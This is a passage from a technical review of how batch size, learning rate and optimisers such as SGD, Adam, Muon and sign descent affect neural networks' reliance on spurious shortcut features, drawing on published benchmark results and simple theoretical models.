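The gradient for c changes sign with c, so c can oscillate around zero. The gradient for r is never negative for positive r, so every oscillation weakens the feature. Near c = 0 the curvature in c is r²/4, and the oscillations grow as long as r² exceeds 8/η. The learning rate therefore sets a ceiling on r, the feature's strength, of about 9 at η = 0.1 and about 89 at η = 0.001. The ceiling is higher for a shortcut that usually works. With a 5% minority, the curvature at the best c is only 0.0475·r²,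 so oscillations don't start until r² exceeds about 42/η.

Rosenfeld and Risteski observed something similar in real networks. They fed a plain block of sky colour through a ResNet-18 during training. The network's internal response to it grew quickly at first, then slowly declined while the predicted class swung back and forth. For a VGG network, they compared GD with a run whose learning rate was small enough to approximate gradient flow. The two behaved alike until GD reached the edge of stability. The responses to opposing features then declined under GD but kept growing in the small-step run. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that finite steps, rather than noise, can weaken a shortcut-like feature.

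This evidence still concerns the size of a feature, and Rosenfeld and Risteski only suggest that the same process might determine whether a network gives up a spurious correlation. Their theorems cover a two-layer linear network with squared error. They prove that the network's sharpness first falls and then rises, but show the later oscillation only in simulations. The model also leaves out partly useful signals, such as shortcuts. They note that some methods that reduce oscillation improve performance on new data.

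Most of their experiments used full-batch GD, but they found similar patterns with SGD at a batch size of 128. The losses of paired groups still moved in opposite directions, though less regularly, because not every batch contains both groups. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value under SGD, although larger steps and smaller batches both keep it lower. With cross-entropy, sharpness also tends to fall at the end of training, because the loss has little curvature at large margins. The edge of stability therefore probably matters most before the network is confident on all the examples.

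In both accounts, the examples misled by the shortcut come to dominate the gradient, which weakens the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to fast growth of the outputs, while Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute it to instability, which arises even without random batches. The second account is hard to reconcile with Mirzaie and colleagues' claim that full-batch GD doesn't reduce shortcut reliance and may increase it. But their theory assumes small steps, so it has little bearing on GD at the edge of stability.

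### Sparse features

Large steps might also favour the core feature by making networks use fewer features. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) start from a familiar pattern in which the training loss plateaus at a large learning rate and drops only when the rate is cut. The longer they kept a network on this plateau, the better it did on new data.

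Andriushchenko and colleagues explain this effect by batch noise. For squared error, they show that an SGD step equals a full-batch step on randomly altered labels, with noise that grows with the training loss. The noise therefore stays high while the loss is on the plateau. In a simple linear model where each weight is a product of two numbers, the noise in one number is proportional to the other, so it acts by multiplication. Multiplying a weight by 1.5 and then by 0.5 leaves 0.75 of it, and repeated fluctuations like this shrink it toward zero. The gradient restores only the weights needed to fit the data. They conjecture that the same happens to features in deep networks. Large steps alone were not enough, since full-batch GD generally missed the sparsest solution.

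They also tested the idea on DenseNets, another type of image network, by measuring the share of distinct, active features for a typical image. Near the output, this share was usually 50–60% with small steps and 10–20% with large ones. On CIFAR-100, in a basic set-up, test error fell from 60% to 35% with large steps. They leave open whether sparsity caused the improvement, and they didn't test on a shortcut benchmark.

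A preference for few features wouldn't always favour the core one. In the one-example problem with w_core + 2·w_spur = 1, the solutions (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally sparse, and the second, which uses only the shortcut, has the smaller weights. The preference helps only if there are minority examples to fit, because the core feature is then enough to fit all the data, while a model that relies on the shortcut needs additional features to memorise the exceptions.

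Barsbey and colleagues confirm that large learning rates make activations sparser, but doubt that sparsity explains the robustness. As they raised the learning rate, unbiased accuracy improved before the activations became sparser, which suggests that sparsity is a by-product. This is a good objection to explaining the robustness by sparsity in the layer they measured, just before the output. But Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured sparsity in the middle of the network and counted strongly correlated neurons as one, and sparsity of that kind could still explain the robustness. The findings on timing are also in tension. On CIFAR-10, Barsbey and colleagues found almost the full benefit after two epochs of large steps, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues found that longer plateaus kept helping.

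### Do large steps even out the margins?

Puli and colleagues suggested that large learning rates imitate a margin-control loss, based on a network trained on CelebA whose majority and minority losses were closer together at the larger learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other data sets. They divided the average majority loss by the average minority loss, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equal.

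| Data set | Small learning rate | Large learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.0039 | 0.0034 |
| Double MNIST | 0.0095 | 0.0000074 |

On both data sets, the minority and majority losses were closer together at the small learning rate. The difference on Colored MNIST is too slight to mean much, but on Double MNIST the average minority loss was about 135,000 times the majority loss at the large learning rate and about 105 times at the small one. Large learning rates can therefore improve robustness without evening out the losses. However, Barsbey and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted every training example, while the CelebA network still had a substantial loss in both groups. Margins might be more even partway through training and less even later, and we couldn't see this from the final losses.

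## Measured effects of batch size and learning rate

The theories in the last two sections all predict that large steps can weaken a shortcut, but they differ on whether this requires random batches. Researchers have varied the batch size b and the learning rate η on shortcut data sets. Robustness usually improved with smaller batches and larger steps, sometimes by more than 20 points, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. It is hard to tell which theory the improvements support, because changing b or η also changes how much training a network gets and how close it comes to instability.

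### Batches from 8 to 256

Mirzaie and colleagues used fully connected networks and ResNets for images and the language model BERT for text. On the image data, they tried six learning rates at each of six batch sizes and kept the rate with the highest worst-group accuracy for each size. The table gives these accuracies in per cent. They come from an online summary of the paper. The summary contains some errors, so individual figures may need correcting.

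| Data set | b = 8 | b = 16 | b = 32 | b = 64 | b = 128 | b = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.7 | 77.7 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 59.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| CelebA | 46.0 | 51.9 | 45.3 | 40.5 | 44.3 | 45.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 67.5 | 68.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 76.3 | 77.9 |

The highest figure in every row is at b = 8 or b = 16. A straight line fitted to each row falls by about 2.7 points per doubling of b on MNIST-CIFAR, 2.4 on Waterbirds, 0.9 on CelebA and 0.6 on the other two. CelebA has no steady trend. Its 11-point range comes from one high figure at b = 16 and one low figure at b = 64, while the results at b = 8 and b = 256 differ by a point.

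The minority share in these experiments was 5%. The share defined earlier is 45% for CelebA, so either Mirzaie and colleagues resampled the images or the 5% refers to a different share, possibly that of men among blond people, which is 5.7% in the standard training set.

Tuning η separately for each b makes this a demanding test of batch size. If accuracy depended only on η/b, a network with b = 256 could match one with b = 8 by using a learning rate 32 times larger, and accuracy would be constant across each row. Accuracy does vary with batch size on Waterbirds and MNIST-CIFAR, perhaps because such large rates were outside the six tested or made training unstable. The variation also fits the theory of Mirzaie and colleagues, in which the GD penalty grows with η and works against the variance penalty.

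As the learning rate increased, worst-group accuracy kept rising after average accuracy had almost peaked. At still higher learning rates, training became unstable and both fell. Worst-group accuracy also varied much more with batch size and learning rate than average accuracy did, which the summary cites as evidence of a separate effect on shortcuts. This is weak evidence, because a change in a small group always moves its own accuracy more than the average. Better evidence is that the gains were larger on biased data sets than on balanced ones, since a general improvement should have helped on both. *The Silent Helper*, a 2025 workshop version of the work, also attributes the gains to more than better overall generalisation, and reports that the networks learned better features. If so, the benefit isn't limited to how the last layer uses those features.

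The language experiments kept η fixed, so η/b fell by the same factor as b rose. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell from 76.8% at b = 8 to 75.2% at b = 256, while average accuracy fell further, from 82.2% to 79.3%. The drop in worst-group accuracy therefore looks more like part of a general loss of accuracy, perhaps from too little training at b = 256, than a sign of greater reliance on negation words.

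The pattern differs on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell from 60.7% at b = 8 to 53.4% at b = 64 while average accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.3%. Small batches may have weakened the shortcut, or they may simply have made the network label more comments toxic. Only a small minority of the comments are toxic, and labelling more comments toxic would raise accuracy on the toxic groups with little loss of average accuracy. Accuracies for all four groups would show which of these happened.

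Mirzaie and colleagues also estimated the implicit penalty in their trained networks. On all five image data sets, networks with a smaller penalty tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. Their theory predicts this, but a correlation across settings can't show that the penalty caused the higher accuracy, because batch size and learning rate could affect both separately. A network can also end training with a low penalty because it has memorised minority examples.

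### Learning rates up to divergence

In their main experiments, Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate at a fixed batch size, usually 100. They kept the learning rate constant during each run, added no weight penalties and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. They raised the learning rate until the run for at least one random seed diverged or lost more than 25 points of test accuracy. Most results are averages over at least three seeds.

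The next table gives the lowest and highest percentage accuracy in each sweep, taken from the supplement by Barsbey and colleagues. All rows except the last give unbiased test accuracy. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is the type of image distortion. In the parity data, the core feature and the shortcut are both parities, and the shortcut involves fewer bits.

| Data set | Network | Range of η | Lowest | Highest |
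|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.1 | 85.4 | 95.6 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet50 | 0.005–0.1 | 23.3 | 34.4 |
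| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| Parity | fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001–0.0001 | 40.9 | 48.2 |

A network that used only the shortcut would score about 10% on the image sets with ten labels and 50% on the parity data. The parity network scored close to 50% at its worst learning rate, so it relied almost entirely on the shortcut there. The lowest and highest accuracies did not necessarily come from the smallest and largest learning rates, but Barsbey and colleagues report that robustness generally increased with the learning rate.

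The CelebA experiment used a network pretrained on ImageNet, the AdamW optimiser and a batch size of 16, and the paper describes gender as the label. The 7.3-point gain is the only worst-group result in the table. The paper reports a similar pattern on Waterbirds, also with a Swin Transformer.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks, because on Colored MNIST accuracy varied across learning rates by about 4 points for the fully connected network and 31 for the ResNet50. This pattern doesn't hold on MNIST-CIFAR, where accuracy varied by 21 points for the ResNet18, 11 for the ResNet50 and 9 for a still larger Wide ResNet. The range of learning rates tested also differed between networks, which may explain part of the difference.

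The learning rate at which training breaks down depends on both the network and the data. Fully connected networks could be trained at η = 0.5 on Colored MNIST but only up to 0.01 on MNIST-CIFAR, although the second network was wider and its data had a larger share of minority examples. Within that narrow range on MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy changed only from 35.2% to 35.4%. A learning rate that helps on one benchmark may therefore be too high to train with on another.

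Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on ImageNet images from 1,000 classes. ImageNet has no group labels, so they measured which parts of an image influenced the prediction. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel as an image changes gradually from a plain baseline to the original. They then used a segmentation network to estimate how much of this influence fell on the background. They report that larger learning rates raised accuracy and reduced the background's influence on ImageNet, as they had on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

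This extends the finding to a much larger data set, but less directly than a group test would. A background can be useful evidence about an object, so a network that ignores it isn't necessarily more robust. Some of the example images also overstate the contrast. For the CIFAR sets, Barsbey and colleagues displayed images that were classified correctly by more than 75% of the networks with large learning rates and by fewer than 25% of the others. Images chosen this way would show a difference even if the two kinds of network did equally well overall.

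### Other settings with similar effects

Barsbey and colleagues also varied other training settings one at a time, using a ResNet18. The L2 penalty is weight decay, and the L1 penalty replaces the squared weights with their absolute values. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) searches for weights around which the loss stays low. The figures are again the lowest and highest unbiased accuracies, in per cent.

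| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 24.3–47.5 | 88.1–96.4 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 26.0–46.2 | 85.4–96.6 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 25.9–46.4 | 85.6–95.7 |
| L1 penalty | 72.9–90.3 | 24.7–46.1 | 87.6–95.9 |
| L2 penalty | 71.7–89.7 | 24.2–47.1 | 86.8–97.1 |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8 | 25.9–40.4 | 85.0–95.9 |
| ASAM | 68.7–91.0 | 26.3–34.1 | 85.7–95.8 |
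| L2 penalty at a large learning rate | 92.2–94.3 | 46.9–48.3 | 96.7–97.8 |

On Colored MNIST, the best results for the seven separate settings lie within 2.5 points of each other. On Double MNIST, the L2 penalty and the batch size both did slightly better than the learning rate. Besides accuracy, Barsbey and colleagues wanted networks that rely on core features and still work after losing many of their neurons. They argue that large learning rates achieve this combination more consistently than the alternatives.

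The first three rows may reflect a single quantity, the effective step length divided by the batch size b. The batch-size settings in the supplement run from 0.01 to 0.3333. These are presumably values of 1/b, so b ranged from 100 down to 3, which raises η/b by a factor of 33 at a fixed learning rate η. Momentum multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by 1/(1−μ), where μ is the momentum coefficient, so raising μ from 0.1 to 0.99 lengthens the effective step by a factor of 90. The learning rate itself varied by a factor of 100 to 250. All three changes produced similar gains, as expected if robustness depends mainly on the ratio of effective step length to batch size.

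On Colored MNIST, batch size changed accuracy by 22 points in the experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, but by less than 4 when Mirzaie and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Here too, a large learning rate may have made up for a large batch, although the two studies used different networks, minority shares and accuracy measures. But on MNIST-CIFAR, tuning still left a gap of 16 points.

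Training with the weight penalties gave almost the same accuracies without a larger learning rate or smaller batches. So a setting can improve robustness without acting through sampling noise, and similar accuracies don't establish a common mechanism. Combining a large learning rate with an L2 penalty gave the best results, but added only about one to two points.

### Model selection and random variation

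Choosing the learning rate by worst-group accuracy requires group labels. The gains reported by Mirzaie and colleagues therefore show what is possible when the worst group can be identified in advance, but they don't establish that the same gains are possible when the shortcut is unknown. Barsbey and colleagues plotted all their learning rates instead of selecting one, but the ranges they report still use the best accuracy on the test data, and they set the upper limit on the learning rate partly by test accuracy. For CIFAR-100, they also ran a more standard procedure with AdamW, a gradually falling learning rate and a validation set, and found the same pattern.

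Taking the best of several noisy results also inflates the estimated accuracy. If six learning rates were equally good and their measured accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the six would exceed the true accuracy by about 6 points on average. This inflation should be similar at every batch size, so it wouldn't produce a trend by itself. But if the six rates suited small batches better than large ones, large batches would have fewer good candidates, which could produce a trend.

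Variation between runs is especially large on CelebA. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports spreads of 3.7 to 8.4 points across different settings of its training method, compared with only 0.8 to 1.9 points on Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds without minority training images. These figures don't apply directly to standard training, but they suggest how much the batch-size results could vary by chance. If batch size had no effect and the standard deviation were 4.5 points, six results would have a range of 11.4 points on average, the same as the range for CelebA. The worst CelebA group probably consists of the 180 blond men, so the gap between b = 16 and b = 64 amounts to about 20 images.

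The Waterbirds trend is harder to attribute to chance. According to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), the test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so the sampling error is under 2 points. The 11.8-point fall is also mostly steady up to b = 64.

The experiments by Barsbey and colleagues show some unexplained variation. Their two sweeps of a ResNet18 on Colored MNIST both start at η = 0.001, but the lowest accuracy is 68.3% in one and 72.3% in the other. The seeds or some other setting must account for this 4-point difference. It is small compared with the gain of more than 20 points from the learning rate, but larger than the differences between the best results for the seven settings.

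Published worst-group accuracies for standard training on Waterbirds differ by as much as the entire batch-size effect. *Importance Tempering* (2022) lists 60.0% and 63.7%, while *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* reports 72.6% for a ResNet50. The second paper also reports 49.4% or 69.9% for a vision transformer, depending on which version of ImageNet it was pretrained on. Batch size and learning rate may explain part of the differences between baselines, but pretraining can matter as much.

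### More noise or more training?

Smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. On Waterbirds, a network takes about 600 steps per epoch at b = 8 and 19 at b = 256. Training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps, equals η/b times the number of examples times the number of epochs. If the number of epochs is fixed, training time and the variance penalty are both proportional to η/b, so a result that varies with η/b could come from either.

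Longer training can reduce shortcut reliance without any noise. In the four-point model with B = 1 and ρ = 0.05, the spurious weight is 37% of the core weight at a training time of 100 and 20% after 32 times as much training. At the same η, b = 8 gives 32 times as much training per epoch as b = 256.

Experiments by Barsbey and colleagues suggest that longer training isn't the main reason for their results, because training past a perfect fit barely changed unbiased accuracy. Their plots for the parity data run to about 15,000 steps for the small learning rate and 3,500 for the large one, so the network trained with the large rate, which was more robust, needed fewer updates. Its steps were larger, however, so its training time, measured as steps multiplied by learning rate, may still have been greater.

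*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* controls better for training time. In one set of runs, all networks trained for 1.5 million steps with learning rate η = 2⁻⁹ and an explicit gradient penalty of strength λ. Test accuracy depended mainly on λ/b, where b is the batch size, although smaller batches did slightly better at the same ratio. Since neither η nor the number of steps changed, more training can't explain the pattern. Repeating the experiment on Waterbirds and measuring worst-group accuracy would show whether the penalty also reduces reliance on shortcuts.

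### Testing the two explanations

If the variance penalty explains the benefit of large steps, that benefit should disappear in full-batch training, because the penalty comes from differences between batches. Loss domination, the mechanism proposed by Barsbey and colleagues, requires only that the model make confident mistakes, so under that explanation large steps should still help in full-batch training. The experiments with batches of 3 to 256 don't distinguish between the two explanations, because loss domination can also depend on batch size.

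The previous section's classifier has only a shortcut weight, which stops growing at a certain margin. At that margin, with ρ = 0.05, minority examples supply half of the logit gradient over the whole training set, but 73% in a batch of eight with one minority example. Small batches therefore occasionally produce steps that push much harder against the shortcut. This might matter in a deep network where the response to a large step isn't proportional to its size.

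Training instability could also produce a batch-size effect. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* finds that Batch Sharpness settles near 2/η, while the sharpness of the full loss settles at a lower level that depends on b and η. Rosenfeld and Risteski propose that features with opposing signals shrink when the curvature they create makes training unstable. If smaller batches keep the curvature from these features lower at the same η, they might also keep the shortcut weaker.

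The timing of the benefit slightly favours loss domination. In another Colored MNIST experiment, Barsbey and colleagues cut η to a tenth after 1,000 steps and found the same pattern as with a constant rate. With 60,000 training images and b = 100, 1,000 steps is 1.7 epochs. During the first epoch every example is new to the network, so the average path has no variance penalty relative to the population loss at the order of the expansion. Most of the large-step phase therefore passed before repeated examples could have much effect. But the penalty continued at reduced strength after the cut, so the experiment doesn't rule it out as an explanation.

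The theories differ most clearly on full-batch training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) compares full-batch training with SGD in a theoretical model, and varies the batch size in experiments on a two-label Colored MNIST. The label is whether the digit is at least 5, and the shortcut is its colour, red or green. The experiments measure shortcut bias on pairs of images that agree in one feature and differ in the other. A network scores 1 if its predictions follow colour alone and 0 if they follow the digit alone. Smaller batches reduced this bias, while adding random noise to the images increased it.

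Li and colleagues use a model from evolutionary game theory. Each training example is a player that strengthens either a core part or a shortcut part of the network, and it does better when its choice agrees with the average update. They prove that full-batch GD ends up mainly training the shortcut part, while SGD mainly trains the core part. The proof uses squared error and assumes that the two parts already exist and don't interact. Mirzaie and colleagues reach the same conclusion about GD for a different reason, so finding that full-batch training fails wouldn't by itself confirm the variance penalty.

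Comparisons of full-batch training with SGD also have to match the amount of training. With 60,000 images and the same number of epochs, a network with b = 128 takes 469 steps for every full-batch step, so it could learn the slower core feature just because it takes more steps. Rosenfeld and Risteski saw full-batch GD weaken shortcut-like features at the edge of stability, but they measured the network's response to those features rather than group accuracy. Comparing full-batch runs on Waterbirds with large and small η, at equal training time, would show whether large steps help without sampling noise. Waterbirds is small enough for full-batch training if gradients are summed over several batches before each update.

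Another test, which none of the experiments above includes, would keep the batches small but give each one the same share of minority examples. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 20, every batch would contain exactly one minority example. In the four-point model, this removes the variance penalty completely without changing η, b or the number of steps. If larger learning rates still improved worst-group accuracy, differences in group composition between batches couldn't be the reason. Real images also vary within each group, so some gradient variance would remain, but not the part that the theory links to the shortcut.

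The reverse test is to train with small steps and add the variance penalty explicitly, as earlier experiments did for ordinary test accuracy. If this restored worst-group accuracy on a shortcut data set, the penalty would be enough to produce the benefit, whether or not confident mistakes also contribute.

Training on each example only once would also separate the explanations. The variance penalty then disappears relative to the population loss, but a network can still make confident mistakes on minority examples. Vyas and colleagues found no lasting advantage from small batches in this setting. They suggest that SGD follows the path of noiseless gradient descent with random deviations around it, but they didn't measure reliance on shortcuts. The parity data would suit this test because a program can generate unlimited new examples, and the core feature and shortcut are known exactly.

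## Adam, Muon and sharpness-aware minimisation compared with SGD

Under SGD, a feature with a larger gradient grows faster, so a strong shortcut initially outpaces weaker features. Adam and Muon rescale the gradient before each step so that weaker features grow at a similar pace to stronger ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes the gradient at a slightly different point, which may have a similar effect. These changes can help a network learn features that SGD would neglect, including both core features and faint shortcuts.

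### How Adam and Muon even out progress

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the squared gradient:

u ← β₁·u + (1−β₁)·g and s ← β₂·s + (1−β₂)·g².

Both averages start at zero, so Adam scales them up to correct for this, which gives û and ŝ. It then updates the parameter by

w ← w − η·û/√(ŝ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A parameter whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore moves as far at each step as one whose gradient is always 1. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, û is g and √ŝ is the absolute value of g, so only the sign of the gradient matters:

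w ← w − η·sign(g).

Theorists often study sign descent in place of Adam because it is simpler. In the one-example problem with w_core + 2·w_spur = 1, GD from zero weights reaches (0.2, 0.4). Sign descent moves both weights equally and reaches (1/3, 1/3).

In the four-point model, sign descent also removes most of the delay in correcting the shortcut, because the core weight grows by η at every step, however small the gradient becomes. With B = 1, ρ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, full-batch sign descent reduces the spurious weight to 11% of the core weight in about 13,000 steps, compared with a billion for GD.

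Small batches can undo this advantage. With b = 8, two thirds of batches contain no minority example, and each of these raises the spurious weight by η, which is as much as any batch can lower it. The spurious weight then grows without limit, and if B is above about 3, the minority margin keeps falling. Adam's usual settings largely avoid this problem because they average squared gradients over about a thousand batches, so a rare large gradient still produces a large step.

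Converging to a different limit does not guarantee robustness either. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a proof that, on separable data, Adam drives a linear classifier toward the largest margin for a given size of the largest weight, rather than for a given Euclidean length. In the earlier noisy example, with ten minority examples, d = 1,000 and B = 10, using the shortcut plus memorised noise roughly requires no weight much above 0.1, whereas using the core feature alone requires a weight of 1, so this criterion would also favour the shortcut.

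Muon evens out progress across whole weight matrices. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix's gradient (averaged with momentum) as G = USVᵀ. This is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength, its singular value, on the diagonal of S. Muon sets all the strengths to one:

W ← W − η·UVᵀ.

An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates UVᵀ by repeated matrix multiplication. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) write in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that Muon's speed has made it one of the new default optimisers, and that DeepSeek used it to train the language model DeepSeek-V4.

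Their theory covers spectral GD, a version of Muon with exact decompositions and no momentum. In a two-layer linear network with squared error and small initial weights, GD learns the directions in the data one at a time, strongest first, and takes time proportional to 1/s to learn a direction of strength s. Spectral GD learns all directions at the same speed and finishes the weaker ones first, in time proportional to √s. For two directions of strength 4 and 1, GD takes four times as long to learn the weaker direction as the stronger one, while spectral GD takes half as long.

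### A task that needs a bent boundary

Vasudeva and colleagues proved that GD and sign descent can learn different features from the same data. In their task, one class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. In one version, the centres lie at (−0.375, 0), (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster and stays further from the other two. The vertical coordinate averages zero in both classes, like the slab coordinates of Shah and colleagues, so a straight boundary can't use it.

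The network has one hidden layer and fixed output weights of +1 or −1. With unlimited data and under conditions on the spacing of the clusters, gradient flow turns every neuron until it points straight left or straight right. The boundary is then the vertical line. Under sign descent, the neurons with positive output weights settle at 45 degrees, half of them pointing up and half down, which gives the boundary

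3·x₁ + |x₂| = 0.

This boundary has two straight pieces and is closer to the best one, which is roughly 2·x₁ + |x₂| = 0 for the clusters above.

The difference comes from a small vertical component in the gradient. A neuron that leans slightly upward responds more to the upper cluster, which pushes it further up. Under GD, the horizontal push is stronger and eventually turns the neuron horizontal, while sign descent makes both pushes the same size. The proof uses a linear loss, −y·f(x), which weights every example equally throughout training, so gradient starvation plays no part.

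The contrast is milder with Adam's long averages, at least when each cluster shrinks to a point. For the same layout, about 35% of neurons point straight right under GD and about 20% under Adam. Adam's boundary was also less bent with batches of 50 than with full batches, but still more bent than SGD's. The gain in accuracy is small, 0.55 percentage points in the version above. Neither coordinate is spurious, so the theorem is about using more features, which may or may not help against a shortcut.

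### Adam against SGD on shortcut data

Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam directly on handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner. In training, zeros had a red patch, and ones and twos had a green one. When the colours were swapped at test time, a small network scored 66.6% if trained with SGD and 86% if trained with Adam. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network. Training stopped at the same loss for both optimisers, which makes the comparison fairer, but each was run with only one learning rate.

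The next experiment used a two-label version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each image shows a 0 or 1 above a car or truck. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, before and after refitting the last layer on group-balanced data.

| Network | ρ | SGD | Adam | SGD, refitted | Adam, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.8 | 14.2 | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 60.4 | 71.4 |
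| ResNet-34 | 5% | 0.2 | 9.6 | 59.3 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 1% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.6 | 69.1 |

Before refitting, the predictions of networks trained with SGD followed the digit almost completely, and those of networks trained with Adam mostly did. Adam's advantage is clearest when a new last layer is trained on the network's features, where it leads SGD by 11 to 23 points. Without refitting, Adam improves little on SGD at ρ = 5% and not at all at ρ = 1%.

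The learning rates may exaggerate the gap. SGD started at η = 0.001, the lowest rate that Barsbey and colleagues tested on a ten-label version of these images. They found that robustness generally rose with η, so a larger rate might have narrowed the gap.

For the Boolean data of Qiu and colleagues, Vasudeva's group searched over learning rates for both SGD and Adam. The core feature was a staircase function of eight values, the shortcut was a single value, and ρ was 0.1. Test accuracy was 89.6% for SGD and 97.9% for Adam with the method of setting initial weights on which SGD did worst. With three other methods, SGD reached 95.0–96.1% and Adam 97.3–98.1%, which reduced Adam's lead from eight points to two or three. The training curves show that both networks learned the shortcut early, but the network trained with Adam soon dropped it in favour of the core feature, while the one trained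 with SGD kept it.

The best evidence on realistic data comes from fine-tuning pretrained networks on the four standard benchmarks. The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the spread between runs.

| Data set | Large batches, SGD | Large batches, Adam | Small batches, SGD | Small batches, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4 ± 3.3 | 76.0 ± 2.0 | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
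| CelebA | 67.6 ± 1.8 | 77.2 ± 8.2 | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 ± 2.3 | 71.2 ± 2.7 | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | 62.9 ± 1.2 | 66.3 ± 3.1 | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |

Large batches here contain 512 or 1,024 examples, and small ones contain 128 images or 32 texts. Vasudeva and colleagues used the same batch size for both optimisers in each comparison, but they tuned both learning rates only in the large-batch runs. In the small-batch runs, they tried two learning rates for Adam and fixed SGD's in advance. This difference in tuning probably explains much of the 26-point gap in worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, where SGD's average accuracy was also low, at 73.0% against Adam's 83.7%. With tuning and large batches, SGD's worst-group accuracy was 19 points higher and the gap shrank to about 3 points.

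The large-batch comparison is therefore the one to rely on. If the spreads are standard deviations, Adam's lead on Waterbirds is about one standard error, and its leads on the other three data sets are between two and three. That is moderate evidence for a benefit. The largest gain, on CelebA, also came with a fall in average accuracy from 93.7% to 90.9%, so Adam's network may simply have answered "blond" more readily. (The paper describes its averages as group-balanced, but this can't be right for CelebA. With the worst group at 67.6%, a balanced average of 93.7% would require more than 100% on the other three.)

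In the large-batch search, Adam performed best with β₁ and β₂ at 0.5 or nearly zero, well below the usual settings. These values make Adam close to sign descent. This fits the four-point calculation, in which sign descent works well only if most batches contain minority examples. A batch of 512 Waterbirds images contains about six examples of waterbirds on land, a minority group.

### When even learning favours the shortcut

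Dragutinović and colleagues found a case where SGD does better. They added a single bright pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that identified the digit, and trained a small convolutional network on the modified images. After tuning the learning rate for each optimiser, they tested the network on digits without the pixel. At the default brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon and also did better than Adam. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

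Finding the point of peak accuracy requires a test set without the shortcut, which people rarely have. But the networks also differed at the end of training. On images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, SGD's network predicted the digit shown more often than the one indicated by the pixel, while Muon's did the opposite. SGD's network still predicted the digit shown more often after training for ten times as long. A linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover both features from either network, so the choice of optimiser affected how strongly the output depended on each feature.

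Every training image carried the correct pixel, so no minority examples could correct a network that relied on it. In a variation, 5% or 10% of the training images had no pixel, and the same reversal appeared on the conflicting test images. Even then, no training image had a misleading pixel, the equivalent of a waterbird pictured on land.

The four-point model helps to reconcile these results with those of Vasudeva and colleagues. From zero weights, GD first moves in the direction (1, B(1−2ρ)), and full-batch sign descent in the direction (1, 1). The shortcut contributes B·w_z to a majority margin and the core feature contributes w_y. Early in training, the ratio of the two contributions is therefore B²(1−2ρ) under GD and B under sign descent. For ρ = 0.05 this gives:

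| Shortcut size B | Shortcut-to-core ratio, GD | Shortcut-to-core ratio, sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 5 |

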